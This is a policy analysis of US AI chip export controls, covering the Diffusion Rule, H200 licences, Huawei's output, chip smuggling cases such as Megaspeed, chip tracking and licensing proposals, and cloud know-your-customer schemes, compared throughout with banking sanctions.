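The most ambitious set of controls was the AI Diffusion Rule, which the Biden administration issued in January 2025, a week before leaving office. It divided the world into three tiers. The United States and 18 close allies could buy chips almost freely. About two dozen countries under US arms embargoes, including China and Russia, could buy practically none. Nearly everyone else, including Kenya, Switzerland and Poland, faced a national limit equivalent to about 50,000 H100s up to 2027. Rhodium Group inferred in *Silent Saboteurs* (2025) that one aim was to concentrate the computing power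 for training large frontier models in the United States and trusted partner countries.

Countries in the middle tier had some ways to get more chips. A government could double its national limit by signing an agreement with Washington on export controls and technology security, and a cloud company could earn trusted status by meeting security requirements. The rule thus came closer than any other chip control to the FATF's method, with published conditions and a reward for meeting them. But the United States wrote the conditions alone, and they were mostly meant to keep chips and model weights from its rivals.

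The rule was never really tested. Most companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply, according to GAO, the US Congress's audit office, but two days before that the Trump administration announced that it would withdraw the rule. BIS called it "overly complex, overly bureaucratic", according to Jenner & Block's *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule*. American chip companies and several partner governments had also protested against it. BIS formally repealed most of it only in November 2026, in a rule mainly about rented computing power, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC Design* (2026). The new rule kept one important part of the old one, the worldwide scope of the Foreign Direct Product Rule for advanced chips.

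### Licensed H200 sales to China

In December 2025, President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved customers in China. The H200 has the same processor as the H100 but more and faster memory. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* describes it as far more powerful than any AI chip American firms could previously sell to China.

The terms appear in BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), which took effect on 15 January. BIS had previously refused nearly all such license applications. It now considers each one individually if the chip's performance is below a limit that admits the H200 but excludes Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips. The exporter must certify that the sale will not delay orders from American customers, and may ship to China at most half as many units of the product as it has shipped to users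 in the United States. The Chinese buyer must screen its own customers, and the application must list any remote users of the chips in China, Russia, Iran and several other countries.

An independent American laboratory must also test samples before the chips go to China. TSMC makes the H200 in Taiwan, so the chips have to enter the United States for the test. Covington's *US Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy for Exports* (2026) concludes that they would then presumably incur a new 25 percent import tariff.

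The United States approved sales to ten Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, but the Chinese government then held up most of the imports. By November 2026, around 600,000 Nvidia H200 chips were in storage in Hong Kong, waiting for Beijing's approval, and several large internet companies had received only about 10,000 each. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China in the quarter ending 25 October. Its interim chief executive then said that the company was no longer shipping them but did not explain why, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026).

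The chips in Hong Kong would have made a real difference. An H200 has about the same peak calculating speed as an H100, so 600,000 of them would provide about two-thirds of the computing power that Epoch AI expects from all the AI chips Huawei makes in 2026. Beijing has been restricting them to reduce its dependence on American technology, even though Chinese companies are short of computing power. In the simplest version of Clayton and colleagues' model, a country that expects coercion makes the same choice.

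The H200 episode is also a poor precedent for restoring access in return for compliance. China had not met any published standard when the United States reopened sales. The decision followed a meeting between Trump and Xi Jinping and months of lobbying by Nvidia, and none of the licence terms dealt with how Chinese developers test or deploy their models. Another government that wanted its access restored could reasonably conclude that it should find something to trade.

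### What Chinese factories can replace

Epoch AI measures computing power in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would give the same calculating speed on paper. It estimates that in 2026 Huawei will make 1.5 million AI chips, equal to 880,000 H100s, and Nvidia will make 5.9 million, equal to 23 million H100s. *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026), a summary of the same research, puts the difference in computing power at roughly 25 times. Huawei makes about a quarter as many chips, and its newest, the Ascend 950, has on paper about a seventh of the speed of Nvidia's B300. Even at the end of Epoch AI's range most favourable to Huawei, its chips would provide only 6 percent as much computing power as Nvidia's.

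The main obstacle in 2026 is memory. About 510,000 of Huawei's 1.5 million chips rely on foreign HBM that Chinese companies stockpiled or smuggled. Another 750,000 use a slower type of memory that Chinese factories can supply in quantity, and only about 240,000 use Chinese HBM. Epoch AI estimates that if Huawei had to rely on Chinese HBM alone, it would make about 1 million H100-equivalents in 2028, compared with close to 100 million for Nvidia. In a deliberately optimistic scenario for Chinese memory production, Huawei would make 12 to 18 million in 2030, still less than a fifth of Nvidia's projected output for 2028.

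*Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*, by the chip-industry analysis firm SemiAnalysis, gives a more favourable view of Chinese production. It estimates that SMIC will be able to process 60,000 advanced wafers (the silicon discs from which chips are cut) a month in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027. If all of that capacity went to Huawei's AI processors, SMIC could produce tens of millions of them a year. This does not really contradict Epoch AI, since processors are of little use without memory, but it suggests that Huawei's output could rise quickly if Chinese companies solved the memory problem.

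Sales in China give a different impression from these production figures. Nvidia's share of the Chinese market for data-centre AI chips fell to 34 percent in the first half of 2026, while Huawei's reached 28 percent, according to figures from the market research firm IDC reported in TechNode's *Nvidia's China AI-chip share falls to 34% as Huawei reaches 28%* (2026). Nvidia shipped 678,000 chips in that period, 44 percent fewer than a year earlier, and Huawei shipped 572,000, up from just over 300,000, according to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *英伟达中国数据中心AI芯片市场份额降至34% 出货量同比降44%* (2026). Cambricon, Hygon, Alibaba's chip unit and Baidu's Kunlun together had another 19 percent of the market.

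TrendForce, another market research firm, forecasts an even smaller foreign share of China's AI server market, at 21 percent for the whole of 2026, down from 34 percent in 2025 (reported in Deng 2026, *Huawei and Cambricon tighten grip on China's AI chip market*). The two firms evidently measure different things, but both describe a rapid move to Chinese chips.

These shares are a poor measure of how well Chinese chips replace American ones. IDC counts a weak chip the same as a strong one and does not say which Nvidia products it included. Chinese makers also gained ground partly because US law and their own government kept better chips out.

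How easily a Chinese chip can replace an Nvidia chip also depends on the task. Training a model takes an enormous amount of calculation, spread over thousands of chips, and mature software to coordinate them. Epoch AI reports that DeepSeek tried to train a model on Huawei's Ascend chips but failed, even with help from Huawei engineers, and went back to Nvidia. Running a finished model is easier. Much of that work depends on how fast data moves out of memory, and Epoch AI thinks the Ascend 950DT may match Nvidia's B300 on that speed per dollar, assuming the Ascend costs about $20,000 and the B300 about $40,000. The B300 still provides 3.4 times as many calculations per dollar.

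The view from China is similar. In *US signals tighter chip curbs as China advances domestic alternatives*, an article in the state-run *Global Times*, Tao (2026) quotes one analyst who says Ascend and Cambricon chips can already run many existing models, and another who names the most advanced lithography machines as a remaining bottleneck. In the trade publication DigiTimes, Li (2026) likewise reports Nvidia's lead in training, under the headline *China's AI chip share tops 50%, but Nvidia still rules frontier training*. A single elasticity of substitution (σ) for AI chips would therefore be misleading, because σ is probably low for training frontier models and much higher for running ordinary ones.

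### The choice facing other countries

Most countries have no equivalent of Huawei, so they would depend on what Huawei could export. Epoch AI's assumed prices allow a rough estimate of the controlled share (ω). At $20,000 each, Huawei's 1.5 million chips would be worth about $30 billion, and at $40,000 each, Nvidia's 5.9 million would be worth $236 billion. Huawei would then have about 11 percent of the two companies' combined sales, so a coalition that controlled Nvidia would hold about 89 percent of the supply by value even if Huawei offered all its chips to foreign buyers.

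With that share, Clayton and colleagues' formula implies that losing the coalition's chips would make foreign AI chips about 16 times as expensive if they are as hard to replace as finance, and about 1.5 times as expensive if they are as easy to replace as ordinary goods. Both figures are probably too low. They are based on the assumption that Huawei has plenty of chips to spare, when it cannot meet demand in China, and they exclude the American chips from AMD, Google and others that a coalition would also control. For a country like Kenya or Indonesia, the real controlled share in 2026 must be close to 100 percent.

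So the chokepoint is strongest against countries that are not the main target of US chip policy. A threat to withhold chips would be serious for a medium-sized country that wanted to train its own models. It is less clear whether the threat would matter much to a country that mainly uses models running in other people's data centres, since such a country buys few chips.

### How wide the gap with China could become

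Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, published on 2 December 2026, estimates how different American policies would change the balance of computing power between the United States and China. It compares the computing power installed in the United States with all the computing power available to Chinese firms, including foreign chips and chips they rent abroad. Including those chips helps to explain why the United States has only about 6 or 7 times as much, even though Nvidia's yearly output is 25 times Huawei's. Much of the computing power that Chinese firms use evidently still comes from foreign chips.

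In one scenario, Washington takes a transactional approach and lets Chinese firms rent computing power from large American cloud companies. The gap reaches 7 times in 2027 and then shrinks. In the other, the United States stops smuggling, restricts renting and takes back the H200 licences. The gap doubles from 6 to 12 times in 2027. What happens by 2030 depends on how fast Chinese chip production grows:

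| US policy | Gap in 2030 if Chinese production grows slowly | Gap in 2030 if Chinese production grows fast |
|---|---|---|
| Transactional | 5 times | 3 times |
| Strict enforcement | 17 times | 5 times |

Strict enforcement more than triples the gap if Chinese production grows slowly. It makes less difference if production grows fast, and the gap is then no wider than under the transactional policy with slow growth. Epoch AI's forecasts suggest that the memory shortage will keep growth slow until at least 2028.

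American policy may affect which column of the table comes true. *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape*, an article by Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-weight models, argues that Chinese chip production has sped up as US controls have tightened. Its evidence is a correlation, and Chinese industrial policy aimed at self-sufficiency long before 2022. But the argument is plausible, since a Chinese developer that cannot buy Nvidia chips has to put its money and engineering time into Huawei's. Controls on lithography machines and memory have the opposite effect, because they make it harder for Chinese factories to meet that demand. The dispute over whether to deny China American chips or keep it dependent on them is largely about which effect is stronger.

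Rhodium Group thinks the most likely outcome is a muddled course between these two scenarios, because Washington fears Chinese retaliation and the president's advisers disagree. A threat that changes with those advisers would be hard to use to enforce a standard.

### Delivered chips keep running

A country builds up computing power over years, and a chip embargo cuts off only new supply. The country can keep using the chips it already has, whereas a blocked payment fails at once.

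A simple formula shows how the effect builds up. Suppose a fraction d of a country's chips wears out or becomes uneconomic each year, and the world's total computing power grows by a factor g. If the country can neither buy nor make new chips, its share of the world's computing power after t years, compared with its share at the start, is

((1 − d) / g)^t

With d at 0.15 and g at 3, a country keeps 28 percent of its relative position after one year and 8 percent after two. A g of 3 may be too high for the next few years. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia will produce 23 million H100-equivalents in 2026 and close to 100 million in 2028, which implies that its output will grow by a factor of about 2.1 a year. If output kept growing at that rate, the installed stock would eventually grow at the same rate. Worldwide growth may be slightly higher, since Epoch AI expects Nvidia's share of the memory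 supply to fall.

| Years after the cut-off | Original computing power still running | Relative position if g = 2.1 | Relative position if g = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 85% | 40% | 28% |
| 2 | 72% | 16% | 8% |
| 3 | 61% | 7% | 2% |

Which column matters depends on what a government wants from AI. If it wants its developers to compete at the frontier, it would lose more than half of its relative position in the first year of an embargo. A government that wants hospitals and tax offices to keep using their current models would still have 85 percent of its computing power, and better algorithms might make up for the loss, so it could ignore the embargo for quite a while.

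Home production limits how far the country can fall behind. Say a country has one-sixth of the leader's computing power, roughly the gap in Rhodium Group's strict scenario before it doubles, and its own factories make 4 percent as much new computing power each year as the leader adds, which is close to Huawei's output compared with Nvidia's. With g at 2.1, new chips make up about 60 percent of the leader's stock at the end of each year. The country therefore keeps 40 percent of its old ratio to the leader and gains 60 percent of 4 percent, or 2.4 percentage points. The leader's advantage grows from 6 times to about 11 after one year, 16 after two and 21 after three.

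After that, the gap levels off at 25 times, the ratio between the two rates of production. If the country made no chips, the gap would reach about 90 times in the third year and keep growing. If its factories could make 20 percent as many chips as the leader adds, the gap would settle at 5 times. An embargo removes the advantage of past purchases within a few years, and after that the country's position depends on what it can make.

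The first-year figure of 11 is close to Rhodium Group's 12, but partly by luck. Some of the computing power in Rhodium Group's estimate is rented and would disappear as soon as the provider closed the account. On the other hand, Chinese production is probably more than 4 percent of what the United States adds, because several Chinese companies besides Huawei make AI chips and Nvidia sells many of its chips outside the United States.

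A country that sees an embargo coming can also stockpile beforehand. Before US controls on high-bandwidth memory (HBM) took effect in December 2024, Chinese firms bought more than 10 million stacks, enough for one to two million Ascend chips. Epoch AI expects this reserve to run out in 2026, by which time it would have weakened the effect of the controls for about two years. Dollar clearing cannot be stockpiled, so a government on the grey list can use the time before its deadlines only to reform or to delay reform. If a club of states gave similar notice before withholding chips, the government could use that time to buy them.

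## Chip smuggling and the firms expected to prevent it

A country that expects an embargo can stockpile chips, and once the embargo begins it can try to buy more through companies in other countries. BIS's licence rules stop these purchases only if chip sellers find out who their customers really are and refuse prohibited buyers. Banks screen customers this way for dollar payments. Chip sellers have some of the same duties, but they see far less of what their customers do and usually have less to lose by being careless.

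### What a bank and a chip seller can see

A new cloud company in Kuala Lumpur that wants 10,000 Nvidia chips will probably order complete servers from a manufacturer such as Dell or Super Micro, which buys the chips from Nvidia. A distributor may also handle the sale, so Nvidia may know little about the final buyer. By contrast, a New York bank that handles a payment from Nairobi at least has the Nairobi bank as a customer.

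The correspondent bank has to investigate the Nairobi bank before opening an account for it. The server maker has to check the buyer's name against US government lists and find out where the buyer and its ultimate parent are headquartered, because it needs a licence to sell to a company with a Chinese parent. The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) also expects sellers to look into warning signs, such as a data centre without enough power or cooling for the chips its owner has ordered.

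A bank and a chip seller must both keep records for at least five years. The bank records the payer and payee of every payment, while the seller's records usually end with an invoice, shipping papers and the buyer's statement of how it will use the chips. If the buyer moves the servers to another country a month later, the seller's records don't change. A bank must also report suspicious activity to the authorities, but chip sellers have had no comparable general duty.

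Sellers sometimes visit customers after delivery, but not always to look for smuggling. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) cites a press report about a broker's $120 million order for a Chinese company. The order was large enough that Nvidia staff visited to make sure the equipment was properly installed.

### What each firm risks by looking away

A firm that cares only about money will keep a doubtful customer as long as the chance of a penalty is smaller than

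profit from the customer / size of the penalty

For the hypothetical Nairobi account, with $200,000 a year at stake against a $1 billion penalty, that chance is 1 in 5,000.

Penalties for breaking export controls have been much closer to the profit from the sales. In 2023 Seagate, an American maker of hard drives, agreed to pay BIS $300 million over sales to Huawei, which BIS said was more than twice Seagate's net profit on them. If the penalty is twice the profit, a seller still gains on average by ignoring signs of a violation, as long as the chance of being penalized is below 1 in 2.

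The real chance is probably much lower. Epoch AI's central assumption is that about a quarter of diverted computing power is detected. If the first sale was legal, the authorities must then show that the seller knew, or had good reason to know, where the chips were going. If they proved this in one in five detected cases, the chance of a penalty would be 1 in 20.

This calculation overstates Nvidia's temptation. When chips are scarce, Nvidia loses little by refusing a suspicious customer because it can sell the chips to someone else. A distributor that refuses one enormous order may not be able to replace it. Individuals can also go to prison. Reuters' *US lawmakers ask whether Nvidia CEO's smuggling remarks misled regulators* (2026) reports that in March 2026 the Justice Department charged three men tied to Super Micro, including a co-founder, with smuggling.

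The US government could also revoke a company's right to export, much as New York's regulator barred parts of BNP Paribas from clearing dollars. Such a threat against Nvidia would be hard to believe, because the government wants other countries to build their AI on American chips.

### Megaspeed

The Singapore cloud company Megaspeed became one of Nvidia's largest customers in Southeast Asia within about two years, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *After Jensen Huang's Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*, which draws on *New York Times* reporting. In October 2023, BIS extended its licence rules to Chinese-headquartered companies abroad. Three weeks later, a holding company transferred Megaspeed to a newly incorporated Singapore entity, and four days after that, Nvidia certified Megaspeed as a cloud partner.

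At the time, Megaspeed had no customers and had never run a data centre. It ended 2023 with $5.7 million in cash. The Chinese internet company Alibaba then committed to being its main customer, lenders provided billions of dollars, and Megaspeed spent billions on AI chips. Its suppliers did not apply for licences because Megaspeed was, on paper, a Singaporean company.

According to *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* (Grunewald, 2026), Megaspeed rented computing power in Southeast Asian data centres to Alibaba and other Chinese companies, which was generally legal. US officials suspect that it also shipped some of its chips to China, but the evidence for this is thinner. Megaspeed imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, worth at least $4.6 billion, between 2023 and November 2025. Nvidia audited the company in late 2025 at the US government's request and found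 about 86,000 of them. Two of the eight data-centre operators that Nvidia said it had visited told reporters or officials that they did not have Megaspeed's servers.

According to *'Troubling and potentially telling'* (Gioino, 2026), Nvidia says it acted before the government did by stopping all sales to Megaspeed in June 2025. BIS had not blacklisted Megaspeed or sent Nvidia an "is informed" letter, the formal notice that a particular customer needs a licence, but Commerce Department investigators had asked Nvidia for its Megaspeed sales records a month earlier. Nvidia later said it had visited more warehouses and identified "substantially" all of the missing chips, but it did not say how many it found there. Megaspeed denies smuggling any chips.

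After Nvidia's decision, Megaspeed reportedly kept receiving chips from other Nvidia customers, possibly including Aivres, the American affiliate of a blacklisted Chinese server maker, according to the Council on Foreign Relations article. When a New York bank closes an account, the customer can also try another bank, but that bank will see every payment and has its own reasons to worry about it. Nvidia may not be able to see who resells a server.

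The government was also slow to act. Commerce began looking into Megaspeed in 2024, according to Public Trust Tracker's *Commerce Department's Megaspeed export-control inquiry and its transfer to the Justice Department* (2026), which also records the department's reply that it acted "strictly by the book". EconoTimes' *Lutnick Agrees to Testify Dec. 10 on Nvidia Chip Export Case* (2026) reports that the Treasury and several other agencies had supported blacklisting the company for months. BIS put Megaspeed and six affiliates on its Entity List, whose members need a licence to receive American goods and technology, in November 2026, 17 months after Nvidia's own ban. *US blacklists Megaspeed* (Stanciuc, 2026) gives the reason as suspected diversion to China. Banks can check every payment against a sanctions list, but chip sellers can't screen customers for suspicions that officials haven't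 disclosed.

In December, two House committees and then the Senate Banking Committee questioned Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang. Hanson (2026), in *Jensen Huang shifts Megaspeed defense ahead of Senate testimony*, compares his written statements. On 1 December, Huang wrote that Megaspeed had not diverted chips to China "to the best of my knowledge". In the Senate version two days later, he wrote only that he had not believed Megaspeed was diverting chips, and added that no company could stop smuggling alone. The senior Democrat on the House Foreign Affairs Committee said Huang had accepted under oath that some Nvidia chips had reached China. According to the committee's Republican majority, he could not say how many chips Nvidia had sold to Megaspeed or what checks it had made.

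Hanson reports that the Justice Department is conducting a criminal investigation, but the department had announced no charges by 1 December, and it remains unproven that Megaspeed sent chips to China. Even if every chip turns out to be in Southeast Asia, Nvidia took many months to say where about 50,000 of them were, whereas a bank could locate a sum of money from its own ledger.

Sellers and lenders have since become much more cautious. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman 2026), an article for SemiAnalysis, cites a report that Nvidia told its manufacturing partners to stop sending AI servers to four Southeast Asian countries. Banks have put loans for related data centres on hold. Part of this follows from a new licence requirement, but the banks' reaction looks much like derisking. Private firms in the chip trade can evidently become strict once they are frightened, and honest customers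 in Malaysia or Thailand then suffer too.

### How much computing power reached China

Megaspeed is one of many suspected cases. In *Covert Compute*, Kondi (2026) used Chinese government records and Southeast Asian trade data to show that restricted Nvidia chips were still reaching China. Grunewald notes that in most known cases, an obscure company orders and receives far more chips than it has an obvious use for. One Bangkok firm reportedly received about $2.5 billion worth of servers. These would have needed over 100 megawatts of data-centre capacity, and Thailand has only a few hundred.

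Nobody can count smuggled chips directly, so Epoch AI estimates the total in two ways. The first method adds up the diversions alleged in court cases and press investigations, which come to almost 300,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. Epoch AI lowers this figure to account for allegations that may be false or exaggerated and raises it to account for undetected smuggling, which gives a median of about 530,000. The second method multiplies the likely number of grey-market dealers in China by the number of chips each sells, which gives about 700,000. Epoch AI's combined estimate is 660,000, with a 90 percent chance that the true number is between 290,000 and 1.6 million.

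Most of this uncertainty comes from the detection rate, which Epoch AI thinks could be from 10 to 80 percent. The same chips can also appear in the evidence for both methods, so their agreement is weaker confirmation than it seems.

SemiAnalysis's *Nvidia and the World Without Jensen* (Patel, Doug and colleagues, 2026) gives a higher estimate. It compares the production of AI chips with where they end up and concludes that enough restricted Nvidia chips reached China to use more than 1.5 gigawatts of electrical power. If an H100 needs about 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the server and cooling, 1.5 gigawatts would run roughly 1.1 million of them. Newer chips do more computation per watt, so the figure could represent close to 2 million H100-equivalents.

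| Source | Period | Central estimate | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 2024 | 140,000 chips | 10,000 to several hundred thousand |
| ChinaTalk | Up to the end of 2025 | 452,000 H100-equivalents | 194,000 to 1.3 million |
| Epoch AI | Up to the end of 2025 | 660,000 H100-equivalents | 290,000 to 1.6 million |
| SemiAnalysis | Published November 2026 | More than 1.5 gigawatts, or very roughly 1 to 2 million H100-equivalents | None given |

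The estimates are not independent. The Washington think tank CNAS (2025) built its model by extrapolating from known cases. The newsletter ChinaTalk started from the CNAS figure, and Epoch AI borrowed part of CNAS's method.

Trade statistics offer a separate way to look for smuggling. Nanos and colleagues note that China reports importing 75 times as much in servers from Taiwan, by value, as Taiwan reports exporting to China. This gap doesn't prove smuggling, because China records where goods were made, Taiwan records where it ships them, and many of the servers are ordinary ones that need no licence. Prices are stronger evidence. Servers arriving in China from Malaysia and Indonesia cost $350,000 to $450,000 each on average, which suggests that many contain AI chips. Nanos and colleagues put the value of such suspicious trade at about $11 billion or more in 2026. Juniewicz's *Trade data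 consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* found that for 2024 and 2025, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China.

Epoch AI's figures imply that China legally imported or made about 1.2 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, so smuggling would have provided about a third of its total supply. Grunewald estimates that only about 40,000 H200s had entered mainland China by November 2026 under the licences granted since December 2025.

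Smuggling has the same effect as a small rival supplier in Clayton and colleagues' formula. If a tenth of the controlled chips are smuggled, the threat of a cut-off weakens about as much as if an outside maker had a tenth of the market. Smuggled chips are a worse substitute than a rival's chips, however, because they can cost one and a half to two times the manufacturer's price.

A smaller country under embargo would not need to smuggle chips on China's scale. Epoch AI's list of cases includes one broker who allegedly moved 4,800 H100-equivalents and another who allegedly moved 2,400. Shipments of that size might be enough for a medium-sized government's own projects. Such a country would lack China's network of dealers, but a few successful orders could undo much of the embargo's effect.

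### What BIS can check itself

BIS has too few people to make up for weak checks by sellers. In 2025 it had fewer than 600 staff, including a single export control officer for Southeast Asia and Australasia, while one large international bank may employ several thousand people in compliance. Its budget was $191 million in 2025, and Congress gave it about $235 million for 2026. Megaspeed's purchases of Nvidia hardware were worth almost 20 times the 2026 budget, which also has to cover controls on other goods, from machine tools to aircraft parts.

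The rule BIS issued in November 2026 requires a licence for AI chips going to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil. BIS can now examine a buyer like Megaspeed before the chips leave, but it also has many more applications to read. BIS still cannot tell from a licence where the chips are a year later.

### Finding out where chips are

Location verification uses the time a signal takes to travel. Each chip holds a secret key. A trusted server at a known place sends the chip a random number, the chip signs it with its key and returns it, and the server measures the delay. Signals in optical fibre cover about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so the chip's greatest possible distance is

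distance in kilometres = 100 × round-trip time in milliseconds

The nearest part of China is about 2,000 kilometres from Singapore. If a server in Singapore receives a valid response from a chip within 15 milliseconds, the chip is at most 1,500 kilometres away and cannot be in China. Slow connections can make a chip seem further away than it is, but never closer. The method depends on the key staying inside the chip. If the owner never connects the chip, it cannot respond, and someone has to check its location in person.

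Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence tool lets customers confirm the identity and location of their chips for BIS audits. On 30 November 2026 Nvidia announced that it would require the tool for cloud companies outside the United States that specialise in renting out AI chips. Fleet Intelligence covers just over 100,000 chips so far, less than 2 percent of what Epoch AI expects Nvidia to produce in 2026 alone.

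A chip registry would be simpler. Sellers and owners would record each chip's serial number, owner and location, and report every transfer. The register would not stop anyone from lying, but it would give inspectors something to check. If a fraction f of the chips is not where the register says, the chance that a random sample of n chips reveals at least one missing chip is

1 − (1 − f)^n

In the first Megaspeed audit, about 37 percent of the chips were missing, and a sample of ten would have had a 99 percent chance of including at least one missing chip. If only 1 percent were missing, inspectors would need to sample 300 for a 95 percent chance of finding one. So a small agency could catch large diversions if it chooses which chips to check and arrives before the owner can replace the missing ones.

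### The bills before Congress

The Chip Security Act would make some form of tracking compulsory. The version that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March 2026, quoted in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), would give the Commerce Department a year from enactment to require that exported AI chips have a security mechanism that reliably shows whether they have been diverted. The methods the department could choose from include location checks and "periodic on-site audits". Rehman objects that periodic audits need not be random or unannounced, and that the deadlines are far too long for such a fast-moving field.

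Chip makers have opposed the bill, though perhaps not because its requirements are infeasible. According to Newsroom America's summary of a report in *MIT Technology Review*, Nvidia privately told Representative Bill Foster, one of the bill's sponsors, that the tracking requirements were technically feasible. Tiahrt (2026) makes the industry's economic case in *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA*, arguing that Congress should keep measures that could harm American chip makers out of the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defence bill.

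As of 5 December, Congress had not finished that bill, and negotiators were considering whether to include the Chip Security Act, but the political mood had turned against the industry. Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026) reports that the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee had for the first time backed a group of bills on chip sales to China. According to the Council on Foreign Relations article, Congress will probably pass the AI Overwatch Act, which would bar sales of Nvidia's Blackwell chips to China for at least 18 months, and the MATCH Act, which would tighten controls on chipmaking equipment. Both would widen the controls without making chips easier to track.

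### Chips that need a renewed licence to run

On-chip licensing would go further than tracking. A secure part of the chip would hold an expiring digital licence signed by the manufacturer or a government agency. The owner would have to request a new licence before the old one expired, perhaps after proving the chip's location. Without a valid licence, the chip would slow down or stop.

On-chip licensing would make countries that use the chips continuously dependent on the licence issuer. Under an embargo, a country whose chips needed a new licence every 90 days would lose all of its computing power within 90 days instead of keeping most of it for years, so stockpiling chips would be pointless. A country that complied would regain access as soon as the issuer renewed the licences, whereas a bank may wait years for a new correspondent.

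The basic idea is familiar, since computer makers already use signed software and paid activation of processor features. It is much harder to protect such a mechanism from a government that owns the chip and can take it apart. The mechanism would also not affect chips already in use, although after two years these would probably provide only about a sixth of the world's computing power.

The main objections concern trust. Anyone who stole the signing keys could keep forbidden chips running, and a fault or attack could shut down hospitals and power companies along with the intended target. Nvidia argued in August 2025 that its chips should have no "kill switches" because of such risks, after Chinese regulators questioned it about possible tracking and remote shutdown in its H20 chip. If Washington could switch off their data centres at 90 days' notice, foreign governments would also have a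 reason to prefer Huawei's chips, even slower ones.

In Clayton and colleagues' model, buyers accept this sort of dependence only if they believe the dominant state will use its power sparingly. Several governments could hold signing keys, and if any one of them could renew a licence, no single government could cut a country off. But any of them could then also protect a friendly country, so the threat of a cutoff would work only when they all agreed.

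## Rented computing power from cloud providers

On-chip licensing would let an issuer switch off chips that a country has already bought. A cloud company can already cut off its customers' computing power, because it owns the chips they use. If a start-up in Nairobi rents 1,000 AI chips from Amazon and Amazon closes the account, the start-up has no chips left and loses access to any models and data it stored with Amazon. A cloud account is therefore the closest thing in AI to the correspondent account that a Nairobi bank holds in New York.

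### What a cloud provider can see

Anyone with a credit card can rent a small server, but a customer who wants 1,000 AI chips has to negotiate with sales staff, so the provider learns at least who is paying. After that, the provider's software handles every request for a server. It checks the customer's credentials and records which chips the customer uses and for how long, to calculate the bill. The provider can stop the service within minutes by suspending the credentials and restore it by lifting the suspension, provided nobody has deleted the data.

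The same records give a rough idea of how large a model the customer could be training:

total operations = number of chips × peak speed × utilisation × time

The provider knows how many chips a customer rents, how fast they are and how long they run, and can estimate utilisation (the share of peak speed achieved) from how much power the servers draw. Multiplying these four figures gives the number of operations performed. For example, 1,000 Nvidia H100s running for 30 days at 40 percent utilisation perform about 10^24 operations.

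The provider cannot tell from the bill whether the customer was training a language model, simulating proteins or running a chatbot. Cloud providers usually promise in their contracts not to look at customers' data, and encryption can prevent them from doing so. A New York bank clearing dollar payments sees more of the information that matters to a regulator.

Resellers make it even harder to identify who is using the computing power. Tan (2026), in *Malaysia to put data centres on alert over US-blacklisted firms*, cites a *New York Times* report that Speedmatrix, a Megaspeed affiliate, operated Nvidia chips for Alibaba in a data centre owned by the Malaysian company YTL. In such an arrangement, the data centre's owner may see little more than the servers and how much electricity they use. Banks face a similar problem when a small bank sends payments through another bank's correspondent account,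 but the payment message still names the original payer.

### Who owns the cloud

Amazon, Microsoft and Google received a little over 60 percent of world spending on cloud infrastructure in late 2025, according to the market research firm Synergy Research Group. In Europe they received about 70 percent, and all European providers together received about 15 percent. According to the Wikipedia article *Data center*, the three companies operated about 59 percent of the world's hyperscale capacity (very large data centres, typically above 100 megawatts) in August 2024, and about 54 percent of all hyperscale capacity was in the United States.

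AI computing power is more concentrated by country. In spring 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the United States had about 75 percent of the total performance of the AI supercomputers it could identify, and China had 15 percent, though its list covered only an estimated 10 to 20 percent of the world total. Oxford University researchers found data centres specialised in AI in only 32 countries, according to a count the *New York Times* published in June 2025. American and Chinese companies operated more than 90 percent of the data centres that other organisations used for AI work.

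US sanctions law binds American companies wherever their servers are, so Washington can order Amazon to drop a customer that uses its servers in Frankfurt. It has no such direct authority over YTL, or over European firms that rent out AI chips, such as Nebius and Nscale. Alibaba and Huawei also sell cloud services abroad. A country that lost its American providers could rent from these companies instead, though it would often get fewer or slower chips.

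### Proposals modelled on banking

Banks' duty to know their customers was the model for the first detailed proposals to regulate AI through the cloud. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) recommended that the US government set a threshold of computing power high enough not to affect ordinary customers. Above it, providers would have to verify customers' identities, keep records and report high-risk cases. Egan and Heim saw two advantages over chip controls: a government could limit how much computing power a customer used, and it could suspend access at any time.

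*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist, Egan and colleagues, 2024) went further and proposed that cloud providers protect models from theft, keep records, check customers' claims about what they are doing, and cut off those who break the rules.

The Biden administration took up part of the idea. In October 2023 President Biden ordered the Commerce Department to make American cloud companies report foreign customers who trained very large models, with a provisional threshold of 10^26 operations. Commerce proposed a rule in January 2024 that would also have required providers to verify the identity of all foreign customers. It would have let the Commerce Secretary restrict cloud accounts for one foreign customer or a whole foreign jurisdiction, much as Section 311 lets the Treasury restrict correspondent accounts. Commerce had not finished the rule when President Trump revoked the order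 in January 2025.

SemiAnalysis, an industry research firm, complained that the AI Diffusion Rule would make customer confidentiality "effectively illegal" by requiring cloud companies to track what customers did with clusters of 10,000 or more chips. Bankers once defended bank secrecy on similar grounds, but they mostly lost over several decades.

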